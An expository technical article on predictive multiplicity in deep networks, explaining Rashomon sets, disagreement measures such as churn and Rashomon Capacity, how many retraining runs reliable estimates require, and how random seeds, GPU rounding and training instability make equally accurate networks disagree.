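# Retraining with Different Random Seeds as a Baseline for Predictive Multiplicity in Deep Networks

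## Models that score alike but predict differently

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several machine-learning models perform about equally well overall but give conflicting predictions for the same input. For example, training a neural network several times on the same data with the same settings can produce models that are right about equally often, but not on all the same inputs.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) give an example from image recognition in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. They trained five copies of ResNet-v2-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Each copy classified about 76% of the test photographs correctly, but the copies chose different categories for some of the photographs. Even when several copies chose the right category, their confidence in it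 could differ greatly. The published examples are a few illustrative photographs, so they show that such conflicts happen but not how common they are.

### Classifiers, runs and seeds

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an X-ray or a loan application, to one class from a fixed list. A neural classifier usually computes a prediction score between 0 and 1 for every class, with the scores adding up to 1, and predicts the class with the highest score. Predictions with a score of 0.9 are not necessarily right 90% of the time, although people tend to read the scores as probabilities.

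The scores depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A 50-layer ResNet has roughly 25 million of them. Training starts from random weights. Each step takes a batch of labelled examples, computes a loss that measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. For classification, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the score on the true class, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30. A training run repeats these steps until the network is finished. Each of the ImageNet runs above went through the photographs 90 times, in batches of 1,024.

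A training run uses random numbers to set the starting weights, the order of the examples, and the cropping and flipping of images (data augmentation). Some networks also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. All these numbers come from a generator that starts from a single number, the random seed. Changing the seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples, and so produces a different finished network. In the literature on multiplicity, retraining means repeating the run with another seed and keeping everything else the same.

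Test accuracy is the share of correct predictions on examples kept out of training. It doesn't show which examples a model gets right. Suppose two networks are each 76% accurate on a set of photographs. If they make identical mistakes, they agree on every photograph. If they never get the same photograph wrong, they disagree on 48% of them. Their disagreement can also fall anywhere between 0% and 48%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove more generally that the share of inputs on which two models predict different classes, which they call churn, never exceeds the sum of the two error rates.

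Whether two copies make the same prediction doesn't show how close their scores are. In a yes/no problem, one copy may score an input at 0.51 for "yes" and another at 0.49, so they predict different answers with nearly equal scores. Two other copies may give 0.55 and 0.95, which lead to the same prediction with very different confidence. Bhojanapalli and colleagues checked whether near-ties explained the conflicts they saw, and found that the full sets of scores also differed substantially between runs. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes models that agree on every yes/no answer but assign people different risks. How large a gap in scores counts as a conflict depends on the application; it might be 5 percentage points in one and 30 in another.

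### From Breiman's effect to a set of models

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named this phenomenon the "Rashomon Effect" after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same incident. It occurs when many different equations from the same class of functions reach about the same minimum error. Breiman's main example was linear regression. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and generally many of the resulting equations fit within 1% of the best one. Breiman illustrated this with three imaginary equations, in which only one variable appears more than once.

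The same essay describes an early case of retraining, in which Breiman ran a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights for each run, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. This troubled Breiman because each solution explained the data differently. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a statistician facing many equally good models cannot determine which of them generated the data. Breiman did not report whether the 32 networks also gave different predictions for particular inputs.

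Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, made the effect into an object with a definition, the Rashomon set. They fix a reference model, which can be any benchmark (a flowchart that an emergency room already uses, say), and collect every model in a chosen class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference. Most later work takes the best model in the class as the reference. In that form, a model $h$ belongs to the Rashomon set if

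$$L(h) \le L(h^*) + \varepsilon,$$

where $L$ is the average loss on a given dataset, $h^*$ is the model in the class with the lowest loss, and ε is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. If $L$ is the plain error rate, the best model errs on 24% of cases and ε is one percentage point, then every model in the class that errs on at most 25% is in the set, however it arrives at its answers.

Fisher and colleagues still focused on explanation, asking how much a well-performing model could rely on race or sex in predicting the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. But they noted in passing that the same method could bound the range of risks that good models assign to one person.

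Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, made those individual predictions the subject and coined the term predictive multiplicity. A problem has it, in their definition, if some model within ε of a baseline model gives a different prediction for at least one example in the data. (They write "ε-level set" where others write Rashomon set.) Their smallest illustration has 100 points in four groups of 25, and four linear classifiers, which are rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold:

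| Features | True class | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | − | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | + | − | − | − |

No linear rule classifies all four groups correctly, and the best possible score is 75 points out of 100. All four classifiers reach that score, but each misclassifies a different group. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, and no point gets the same prediction from all four. This happens even with ε = 0, so a stricter accuracy requirement would not narrow the choice to one classifier.

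The numbers were lower on real data but still large. On records from the COMPAS debate, where the task was to predict rearrest, Marx and colleagues found a linear classifier that reversed 17% of the best classifier's predictions, though its error rate was only one percentage point higher. For 44% of the people, some classifier within that tolerance contradicted the best one. Across their eight recidivism datasets, this share ranged from 4% to 53%. These figures are higher than retraining would give, partly because the best classifier was wrong about a third of the time, which leaves a lot of room for conflict. Marx and colleagues also searched for the models that disagreed most, instead of sampling models trained with new seeds.

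### How close is close enough

The definition depends on ε, which has no natural value. Marx and colleagues argue for a tolerance above zero because a model that performs slightly worse on the available data may perform better in deployment. They suggest setting ε from the uncertainty in the performance estimate, so that the set probably contains the model that would do best in deployment.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, apply that idea to medical images. For each of 20 combinations of dataset and network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Only two of the 1,000 copies were significantly less accurate than the best of their 50, although measured accuracy varied by up to 16% within one combination (a ResNet50 on breast ultrasound images). This is partly because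 the test is lenient. With few test images the margin of error is wide, so models with quite different accuracy can pass as equally good. Keeping the copy with the best score on the validation data, the examples reserved for choosing between models, did not solve the problem, because within a group of 50 that score was a poor predictor of accuracy on the test data.

The choice of data for measuring loss also matters. Marx and colleagues use training error, which is reasonable for linear rules whose training and test errors are nearly equal. A deep network can often fit its training data almost perfectly, so training loss does a poor job of separating good copies from bad ones, and loss on held-out data is a better measure.

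### Sampling and changed data

Random sampling in a chatbot is easy to confuse with the effect of a training seed. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on two occasions, even with the same weights, because the software draws each next word at random in proportion to the scores the model assigns. This draw has its own random seed, separate from the training seed. Always taking the top-scoring word removes nearly all of this variation, but not the differences between two training runs. An ordinary image classifier makes no such draw, so one trained copy gives the same photograph the same label every time, and two copies can disagree only if their weights differ.

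Changes in the training data can also produce models that score alike but predict differently. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. Companies face a version of this problem whenever they update a model with new data or extra features, and the term "churn" comes from work on it. Bhojanapalli and colleagues hold the data fixed to isolate the effect of the training procedure. In practice, an update on new data normally also uses a new seed, so some of the predictions that change between versions would have changed even if the model had been retrained on the old data.

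Another reason to isolate the seed is that choosing one is about as arbitrary as a choice can be. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts the choices behind a model by whether developers make them with a known effect in mind, out of convention, or arbitrarily. Most choices are a mixture of these. A developer can, at least in principle, defend one dataset or network design over another, but *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) counts the seed among the decisions that developers cannot make in an informed way.

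### What is at stake, and the usual method

An arbitrary choice between equally accurate models can decide a person's outcome. One bank model may refuse a loan to an applicant whom another would accept, and any explanation of the refusal then reflects the choice of model as well as the applicant's finances. In the medical study by Lockfisch and colleagues, the share of test images on which the 50 copies did not all give the same diagnosis ranged from 1.2%, for one network on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. But conflict between models is not always bad. Ganesh and colleagues warn that if every institution relies on the same model, all of them turn away the same people.

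Marx and colleagues could compute their figures exactly because linear classifiers are simple enough to search. Nobody can list all the good settings of a network with millions of weights, or even identify the best one. According to *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024), researchers usually retrain such models many times with different seeds, discard any run whose loss is more than ε above the reference, and compare the predictions of the rest. The remaining models form the empirical Rashomon set, a finite sample from the full one. (Fisher and colleagues use the same phrase for the complete set of models that come within ε on the data at hand.) For instance, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, train pools of 100 networks and look for inputs on which at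 least two of the near-best ones disagree.

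## How retraining measures multiplicity and how many runs it needs

A retraining study produces a table with one row for each input and one column for each run. Every measure of predictive multiplicity summarizes that table.

Building the table takes four steps. The researcher first fixes everything except the seed, including a set of held-out inputs on which to compare the finished networks. The researcher then trains the same network in m complete runs, each with a different seed. Apicella and colleagues, for example, use the numbers 1 to 100 as the seeds for their 100 runs.

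The third step is to measure each network's loss or error rate on held-out data and discard the networks outside the tolerance ε of a reference, usually the best run in the pool. The best run is likely to improve as the pool grows, so the cutoff tends to get stricter. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, derive ε from the uncertainty in the measured loss, as Marx and colleagues do. This uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples, so quadrupling the examples roughly halves ε.

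Some studies don't filter runs by accuracy. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, keep every run because they study training that adds noise to protect privacy, and choosing runs by accuracy would weaken that protection. Their formulas, given later in this section, also work for runs that pass an accuracy cutoff, as long as the runs are independent. A cutoff that depends on the best run in the pool makes them slightly dependent.

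In the last step, the researcher runs the remaining networks on every held-out input and stores their scores as well as their predicted classes. Training takes most of the compute, so it makes sense to calculate several measures from the same stored outputs.

### Measures based on decisions

The following made-up example has five runs, A to E, and ten inputs with yes/no answers.

| Input | Correct answer | A | B | C | D | E | Share of runs saying yes | Pairs of runs that disagree |
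|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5/5 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5/5 | 0 of 10 |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5/5 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | no | no | no | no | no | no | 0/5 | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | no | no | no | no | no | no | 0/5 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5/5 | 0 of 10 |
| 7 | no | no | no | no | no | yes | 1/5 | 4 of 10 |
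| 8 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 4/5 | 4 of 10 |
| 9 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 3/5 | 6 of 10 |
| 10 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | 2/5 | 6 of 10 |

Run D is 70% accurate and the others are 80% accurate, so all five stay in the set if ε is ten percentage points. All five are wrong about input 6, which no measure of disagreement can detect.

**Pairwise disagreement** is another name for churn. A and B differ on inputs 9 and 10, so their churn is 20%. Five runs form ten pairs, whose churn ranges from 10% (A and D) to 30% (C and D) and averages 20%.

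**Per-input disagreement**, μ(x), describes a single input. Kulynych and colleagues define it as twice the probability that two independently trained networks disagree about the input. If p is the probability that a run says yes, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1−p), because either the first says yes and the second no, or the reverse. Doubling this gives

$$\mu(x) = 4p(1-p),$$

which is 0 when all runs agree and 1 when the answer is a coin flip. Putting the observed shares into the formula gives 0.64 for inputs 7 and 8 and 0.96 for inputs 9 and 10.

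**Ambiguity** is the share of inputs on which the set contains a conflict, here 4 of 10, or 40%. Marx and colleagues count the inputs on which at least one model differs from a baseline model, while Apicella and colleagues count those on which any two models differ. For predicted classes, the two counts are equal if the baseline belongs to the set, because when two runs differ, at least one must differ from the baseline. The counts can differ if the baseline is outside the set, such as an older system that is no longer accurate enough to qualify.

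**Discrepancy** is the largest share of predictions that changes when a single other model replaces the baseline. It is 20% with A as the baseline and 30% with C, although A and C are equally accurate. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus ε, which is 50% in this example. Ambiguity has no such limit, and in their example of four linear classifiers it is 100% while discrepancy is 50%.

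For a bank with several candidate models, ambiguity is the share of applicants it would send to a human if it refused to automate any decision on which the models conflict. Discrepancy is the largest share of applicants whose outcome could change if the bank replaced its current model with another from the set.

Tightening the tolerance can affect the measures differently. Setting ε to five points excludes run D. The other four runs still disagree on the same four inputs, so ambiguity stays at 40%. Average churn also stays at 20%, but the discrepancy for baseline C falls from 30% to 20%.

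With more than two classes, the natural version of per-input disagreement is the share of pairs of runs that choose different classes, which Apicella and colleagues use. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Kulynych and colleagues instead treat each network as ten yes/no classifiers, one per class, and average the ten disagreements. If the yes/no answers follow from the top-scoring class, two networks that choose different classes differ on only two of the ten answers. The average disagreement is then 0.4 times the churn, whereas in an ordinary yes/no task it is twice the churn.

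### Measures based on scores

Other measures use the scores themselves. Here are possible scores for "yes" on three of the ten inputs, where a score above 0.5 means yes:

| Input | A | B | C | D | E | Decisions | Score variance | Viable prediction range | Rashomon Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 | all yes | 0.020 | 0.55–0.95 | 1.13 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 3 yes, 2 no | 0.027 | 0.40–0.85 | 1.12 |
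| 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 2 yes, 3 no | 0.0003 | 0.47–0.52 | 1.00 |

**Score variance** is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.14 for input 1 and 0.02 for input 10. Inputs 9 and 10 have the same μ(x) but very different variances. Input 1 has a μ(x) of 0, but its scores vary almost as much as those for input 9.

The **viable prediction range** runs from the lowest to the highest score that any model in the set gives the input. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* defines it and gives the example of a person whose risk is 9.3% in one model and 40% in another. The paper also defines score versions of ambiguity and discrepancy, which count an input as conflicting when a model's score for it differs from the baseline's by at least δ. For these versions, it does matter whether runs are compared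 with a baseline or with each other. Suppose δ is 0.35 and A is the baseline. On input 9, every run's score is within 0.30 of A's, so the input does not count as conflicting, even though D and E are 0.45 apart.

**Rashomon Capacity** handles any number of classes at once. A network's scores for an input form a probability distribution over the classes, and Hsu and Calmon measure how widely these distributions spread:

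$$m_C(x) = 2^{C(x)}, \qquad C(x) = \max_{w}\,\min_{q}\,\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h_i(x)\,\|\,q\big).$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the list of scores from model i, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (in bits), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For any weighting w of the models, the inner step finds the distribution q with the smallest average distance from the models' scores. The outer step finds the weighting that makes this average distance largest. The result is 1 when all models give the same scores. It reaches the number of classes, c, only when each class gets a score of 1 from some model.

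Hsu and Calmon prove that at most c models determine the capacity of any one input, even if the set is infinite. In a yes/no task these are the models with the lowest and highest scores, so Rashomon Capacity depends only on the two ends of the viable prediction range. They acknowledge that the capacity can look small even when the scores differ a lot. In one of their examples, two models give a class scores of 0.85 and 0.10, and the formula gives only about 1.37 on a scale from 1 to 2.

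The formula also works on decisions if the predicted class is given a score of 1. Inputs 9 and 10 then have a capacity of 2, and input 1 has a capacity of 1. Hsu and Calmon recommend reporting scores and decisions together. That seems right, because a person whose application falls just under a threshold has a real grievance about an arbitrary refusal, even if every model gave nearly the same score.

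### Why some measures rise with the number of runs

Suppose that 99% of runs would classify an input as positive and 1% as negative. Two runs then give different predictions for it with probability 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%. The probability that 100 runs all classify it as positive is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of groups of 100 runs contain at least one negative prediction. The input counts towards ambiguity in those groups, even though only the number of runs has changed.

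| Share of runs that dissent | Chance that two runs disagree | Chance of a conflict among 10 runs | Among 100 runs | Among 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 18% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Churn, μ(x) and score variance are averages over runs or pairs of runs. With unbiased estimators, more runs make the estimates more precise without systematically raising or lowering them. Ambiguity, discrepancy, the viable prediction range and Rashomon Capacity depend on the most extreme runs in the set. Adding a run can raise them or leave them unchanged, but cannot lower them unless it tightens the cutoff and so excludes another run.

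Ambiguity from 100 runs therefore cannot be compared with churn from five, or even with ambiguity from ten. If 1% of runs differed from the rest on each input in a test set, churn would be 2% and the ambiguity of 100 runs would be about 63%. Lockfisch and colleagues report ambiguity from 50 runs for medical images, and their figures would have been lower with ten. A researcher who has all the predictions can correct for the number of runs by drawing many random groups of ten from a larger pool and averaging their ambiguity.

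According to *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, any estimate from a finite set of models underestimates the true multiplicity. This holds for measures that depend on extremes, but not for averages. For example, if a sample of five runs contains two dissenting runs when their long-run share is 10%, the estimate of μ(x) will be too high. Averages also need a probability for each model. The definition of the Rashomon set doesn't supply one, but retraining does, because some networks come out of training more often than others.

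Identical predictions from a finite number of runs don't prove that an input is stable, either. If 3% of runs give a different prediction, there is still about a 5% chance that 100 runs will all match. So 100 matching runs only show, with 95% confidence, that the share of runs with a different prediction is below about 3%.

### Estimating disagreement for one input

Researchers know only the observed share of runs that say yes, $\hat p$, and not the true probability p. Simply putting $\hat p$ into 4p(1−p) gives an answer that is too low on average. The extreme case is a single run, which never disagrees with itself, so the formula gives 0 for even the most unstable input. With two runs, the average result is half the true value. In general it falls short by a fraction 1/m, and Kulynych and colleagues correct for this:

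$$\hat\mu(x) = 4\,\frac{m}{m-1}\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p).$$

This estimator is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions of the study equals μ(x). It equals twice the share of pairs of runs that disagree. In the worked example, 4 of 10 pairs disagree on input 8, so the estimate is 0.80 instead of the uncorrected 0.64. On input 9 it is 1.20, which is above the maximum possible μ(x), because an estimate from five runs for a single input is rough. Averaged over the ten inputs, the estimate is 0.40, twice the average churn of 20%. Two studies of the same yes/no predictions could therefore report figures that differ by a factor of two, depending on which measure they chose.

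Kulynych and colleagues also bound the error. With probability at least 1−ρ,

$$|\hat\mu(x)-\mu(x)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{m-1} + \frac{4m}{m-1}\,\eta\,(1+\eta), \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2m}}.$$

The proof first uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent bounded quantities, to show that the observed share $\hat p$ differs from p by more than η with probability at most $2e^{-2\eta^2 m}$. Setting this bound equal to ρ gives the formula for η. The proof then calculates how much an error of η in the share can change 4p(1−p).

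For 95% confidence, ρ is 0.05. The bound then takes these values, where the last column covers 10,000 inputs at once:

| Runs | Largest error for one input | Largest error for any of 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | above 1 |
| 100 | 0.63 | above 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 5,000 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Since μ(x) lies between 0 and 1, an error bound of 0.95 is nearly useless and one above 1 is useless. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes about four times as many runs. Solving the formula for m gives about 3,100 runs for an error of at most 0.1 on one input.

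Few deep-learning studies train nearly this many models. Kulynych and colleagues trained 5,000 logistic regression models per setting on small tabular datasets, but only 50 networks per setting on CIFAR-10 because of the computation required. Larger collections exist. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses a public one that contains a small CIFAR-10 network trained from 1,000 seeds, enough for a bound of 0.18.

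The bound also requires the runs to be independent, and there can be fewer independent runs than finished networks. *Equivalence testing* uses MultiBERTs, a collection of 25 copies of the language model BERT, each with its own seed for pretraining, the long first stage of training. Using five seeds for the shorter fine-tuning stage gives 125 networks, but those that share a pretrained copy are not independent of each other. The paper therefore keeps one fine-tuning seed per copy and counts 25 runs.

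### Many inputs at once

Studying more inputs doesn't require new runs, because each network can make predictions for all of them. But if each of 10,000 estimates had a 5% chance of being off by more than its error bound, about 500 of them could be off by that much.

Kulynych and colleagues use the union bound to guarantee all the estimates together. The chance that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, so keeping the total at 5% over 10,000 inputs means allowing each input a failure chance of 5% divided by 10,000, or 0.0005%. In the formula, ln(2/ρ) becomes ln(2k/ρ), where k is the number of inputs.

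Meeting this much stricter requirement takes only moderately more runs, because the chance of a large error falls exponentially with the number of runs. Making that chance 10,000 times smaller raises the logarithm in the bound from 3.7 to 12.9, so the researcher needs about 3.5 times as many runs. For an error of at most 0.1 on every input, the number of runs needed grows from about 3,100 for one input to about 10,900 for 10,000 inputs and 14,700 for a million.

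Estimating only the average disagreement over a test set takes far fewer runs. The estimate for each input is unbiased with two or more runs, so their average is unbiased too, and many of the individual errors cancel. Some error remains because all the estimates come from the same runs, so one unusual network affects many inputs. A handful of runs can still give a usable average, but not a reliable estimate for any particular input.

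### Why the bound is pessimistic

The bound combines two worst cases that cannot happen together. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible random variation in $\hat p$, which occurs when p is 0.5. But the curve μ(x) = 4p(1−p) is flat there, so a small error in p barely changes it. The second part of the proof uses the curve's steepest slope, which occurs near p = 0 or 1, where the runs nearly always agree and $\hat p$ varies very little.

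A standard approximation takes both effects into account. For a reasonably large number of runs, the standard deviation of the estimate is about

$$4\,|1-2p|\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}},$$

which is never more than $1/\sqrt{m}$. The worst case is an input on which about 15% of runs dissent. With 100 runs the standard deviation is then 0.1, so about 95% of estimates fall within 0.2 of the true value, compared with the guaranteed 0.63. With 5,000 runs the comparable figures are 0.03 and 0.08. The gap is wider at small m because the extra terms in the bound, 1/(m−1) and η², shrink faster than the main term and matter only when runs are few.

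Kulynych and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeatedly drew m models from their pool and measured the actual error, but they tested only one arbitrarily chosen input. The calculation above makes the result more convincing than that test alone would. An error of 0.2 is still large for a decision about one person, because an estimate with that error could not reliably distinguish an input with μ(x) of 0.3, where about 8% of runs disagree with the majority, from one with 0.5, where about 15% do.

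### How researchers choose the number of runs in practice

Apicella and colleagues justified their 100 runs with a bootstrap check. They drew random samples of 10 to 100 models from each pool, 500 per sample size, and calculated the fraction of each sample within ε of its best model. They repeated this across 80 combinations of dataset, batch size and source of randomness, with ten values of ε.

| Models in the sample | Median standard deviation of the fraction | Median distance from the full pool's fraction |
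|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.143 |
| 30 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| 50 | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.012 |

As expected, the standard deviation falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models, and it never suddenly settles. If the trend continued, a standard deviation of 0.01 would take about 1,000 models. The last column is less informative than it looks because the full pool has only 100 models, so a sample of 100 is bound to come close to it, whether or not the pool represents what further training would produce. The large distance at ten models probably also reflects the moving cutoff, because a small sample often misses the best networks, which loosens the cutoff and lets more of its members pass.

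The check also tests only whether the fraction of runs that pass the third step of the procedure as near-best models is stable. It does not measure how often those models contradict each other on a given input. The median standard deviation of 0.032 and the 0.63 bound for μ(x) at 100 runs therefore describe different quantities, and neither corrects the other. Apicella and colleagues say that 100 models may not be enough for other datasets, architectures or measures.

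Other evidence suggests that small sets can work if their models are sufficiently different. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), ambiguity levelled off early as the set grew on ACSEmployment, a dataset for predicting whether people have a job. Small sets also came close to the score-based ambiguity of about 2 million decision trees. But these sets combined changes in the data with changes in the models' parameters, so the result doesn't show that a few new seeds would do as well. Hsu and Calmon found that ten well-chosen networks out of 163 reproduced most of the spread in scores on the COMPAS data, but they needed all 163 to choose the ten.

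The type of variation between runs can affect measured multiplicity much more than the number of runs. *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (2026) studies algorithms that predict which mature type a developing cell will become. Across 24 variations of one algorithm's settings, 3.8% of cells received conflicting assignments, and a further run with a new seed raised this to 3.9%. Adding twelve versions of a second algorithm, Palantir, raised it to 20.4%. Groups of eight runs gave rates from 0.7% to 20.3%, so two analysts who each used eight runs could report rates that differ by a factor of about thirty. The rate should vary less between groups of runs that differ only in their seeds, since those runs all come from the same training procedure.

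## How a change of seed produces a different network

The seed determines the network's starting weights before the first training step. It also controls the order of the examples and the randomness in data augmentation and dropout, which affect every step.

Most programs draw each starting weight from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width depends on how many inputs the unit receives. The weights need to differ because two units in a layer that started with identical weights would compute the same thing and receive the same updates, so they would tend to stay identical.

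The order of the examples determines which ones share a batch. On every pass, the program shuffles the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and splits them into 98 batches, using a batch size of 512. Each batch gives a slightly different estimate of the direction that reduces the loss, so two networks that start out identical but see the examples in different orders receive different weight updates.

Augmentation randomly alters the training photographs. One common recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border, cuts out a random window of the original size and sometimes flips the result horizontally. This gives 162 possible versions of each photograph, and the generator determines which one is used on each pass. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 sets the outputs of a new random selection of about half the units in a layer to zero at each step.

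Ordinary retraining changes every source of randomness at once. A researcher can also give each source its own seed and vary one at a time to see how much disagreement it produces.

### What the seed does not control

Most networks train on graphics processors (GPUs), which add a source of variation that no seed controls. Computers store numbers with limited precision, about seven significant digits in the usual 32-bit format, and round after every operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because 1.004 rounds down to 1.00 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.00 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01.

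A GPU may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that different hardware combines the partial results in different patterns. Even on a single GPU, the order can vary from run to run because fast libraries don't fix it. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one operation in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks. Users can switch this variation off, which reduces speed by about 15%, but they can't control it with a seed.

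### Varying one source at a time

Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested how much each source contributes by training a ResNet-32, a 32-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 five times in each of several settings. To fix the data, they generated the shuffled and augmented photographs in advance and stored them, so that every run saw the same images in the same order. Accuracy was about 91.7% throughout. On ordinary processors (CPUs), churn was:

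| Held fixed across runs | Churn |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.96% |
| Starting weights | 5.74% |
| Data order and augmentation | 7.87% |
| Both | 0% |

The effects of initialization and data order on churn are not additive. Fixing the data order alone removes 0.1 points of churn and fixing the starting weights alone removes 2.2, but fixing both removes all 8. Churn therefore can't be split into a percentage caused by initialization and a remainder caused by data order.

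On a GPU, fixing only one source of randomness gave similar churn (5.85% and 7.73%), and fixing both still left 3.7%. The weights of supposedly identical runs diverged within 100 steps. Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran the same training for 10,000 steps on CPUs and got identical weights each time, so the GPU was the only remaining cause.

Summers and Dinneen used many more runs, training 100 ResNet-14 networks on CIFAR-10 for each source of randomness or combination of sources. The networks trained for 500 epochs and reached about 90% accuracy. To test a single source, the researchers fixed the seeds of the others and kept cuDNN in deterministic mode.

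| What varied between runs | Average pairwise disagreement | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10.7% | 0.23 |
| Data order | 10.6% | 0.25 |
| Augmentation | 10.7% | 0.23 |
| cuDNN only | 10.5% | 0.22 |
| All four | 10.7% | 0.26 |

All the rows are nearly the same. Rounding noise in a GPU library produced as much disagreement as a new set of starting weights, and varying everything together added nothing. Other measures of difference showed the same pattern. Averaging the predictions of two networks raised accuracy by about 1.8 points whichever source of randomness varied, which suggests that their errors differed to the same extent. The result also held outside image recognition. For a small language model trained on newspaper text, pairwise disagreement was 17.3% when only the starting weights varied, 17.3% when only dropout and similar random operations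 varied, and 17.4% when both varied.

### Why small differences grow

To explain the equal rows, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They trained a ResNet-14 twice with the same random choices, but in the second run they changed the last binary digit of one first-layer weight, a change such as −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks were 25.56% and 25.74% accurate after one pass through the data, and 30.85% and 41.27% after three. Both finished at about 90%, but they were different networks. Over 100 runs that each changed a random weight in this way, average disagreement was 10.6%.

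Training is unstable, meaning that it amplifies small differences between copies of a network. The rows in the table are nearly identical because any source of randomness that changes even one weight slightly starts this amplification. Adding more sources has no further effect because the smallest change already produces almost the full difference between the trained networks.

A sketch of the arithmetic shows where the growth comes from. Suppose two copies have weights that differ by a small vector $\delta_t$ at step t, and both then take the same plain gradient step with learning rate η, the number that sets the step size. Their difference becomes

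$$\delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta H)\,\delta_t,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss surface curves between the two copies. Along a direction with curvature λ, the gap is multiplied by 1 − ηλ. If λ is positive and the learning rate is not too large, this factor lies between −1 and 1 and the gap shrinks. If λ is negative, the factor is above 1 and the gap grows. It also grows, with alternating sign, where the surface is so steep that ηλ exceeds 2.

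For a linear classifier with the usual loss, λ is never negative. The loss surface is a single bowl, so copies that see the same batches cannot drift apart at a suitable learning rate. A hidden layer removes this guarantee. The smallest example is a model with two weights, u and v, that multiplies its input by uv and is trained on one example with input 1 and target 1. Its loss, (uv − 1)², has two minima on the diagonal u = v, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the surface curves downwards between them at (0, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, a copy that starts at (0.001, 0.001) has weights that grow by about 20% per step at first and ends at (1, 1), while a copy that starts at (−0.001, −0.001) ends at (−1, −1).

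Summers and Dinneen's experiments match this account. The table gives average pairwise disagreement. The last row is for MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, and the others are for CIFAR-10.

| Model | Only starting weights vary | All sources vary | One weight changes by one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 24.2% | 24.9% | 23.4% |
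| One hidden layer, convolutional | 12.5% | 12.7% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Small network on MNIST | 0.54% | 0.56% | 0.30% |

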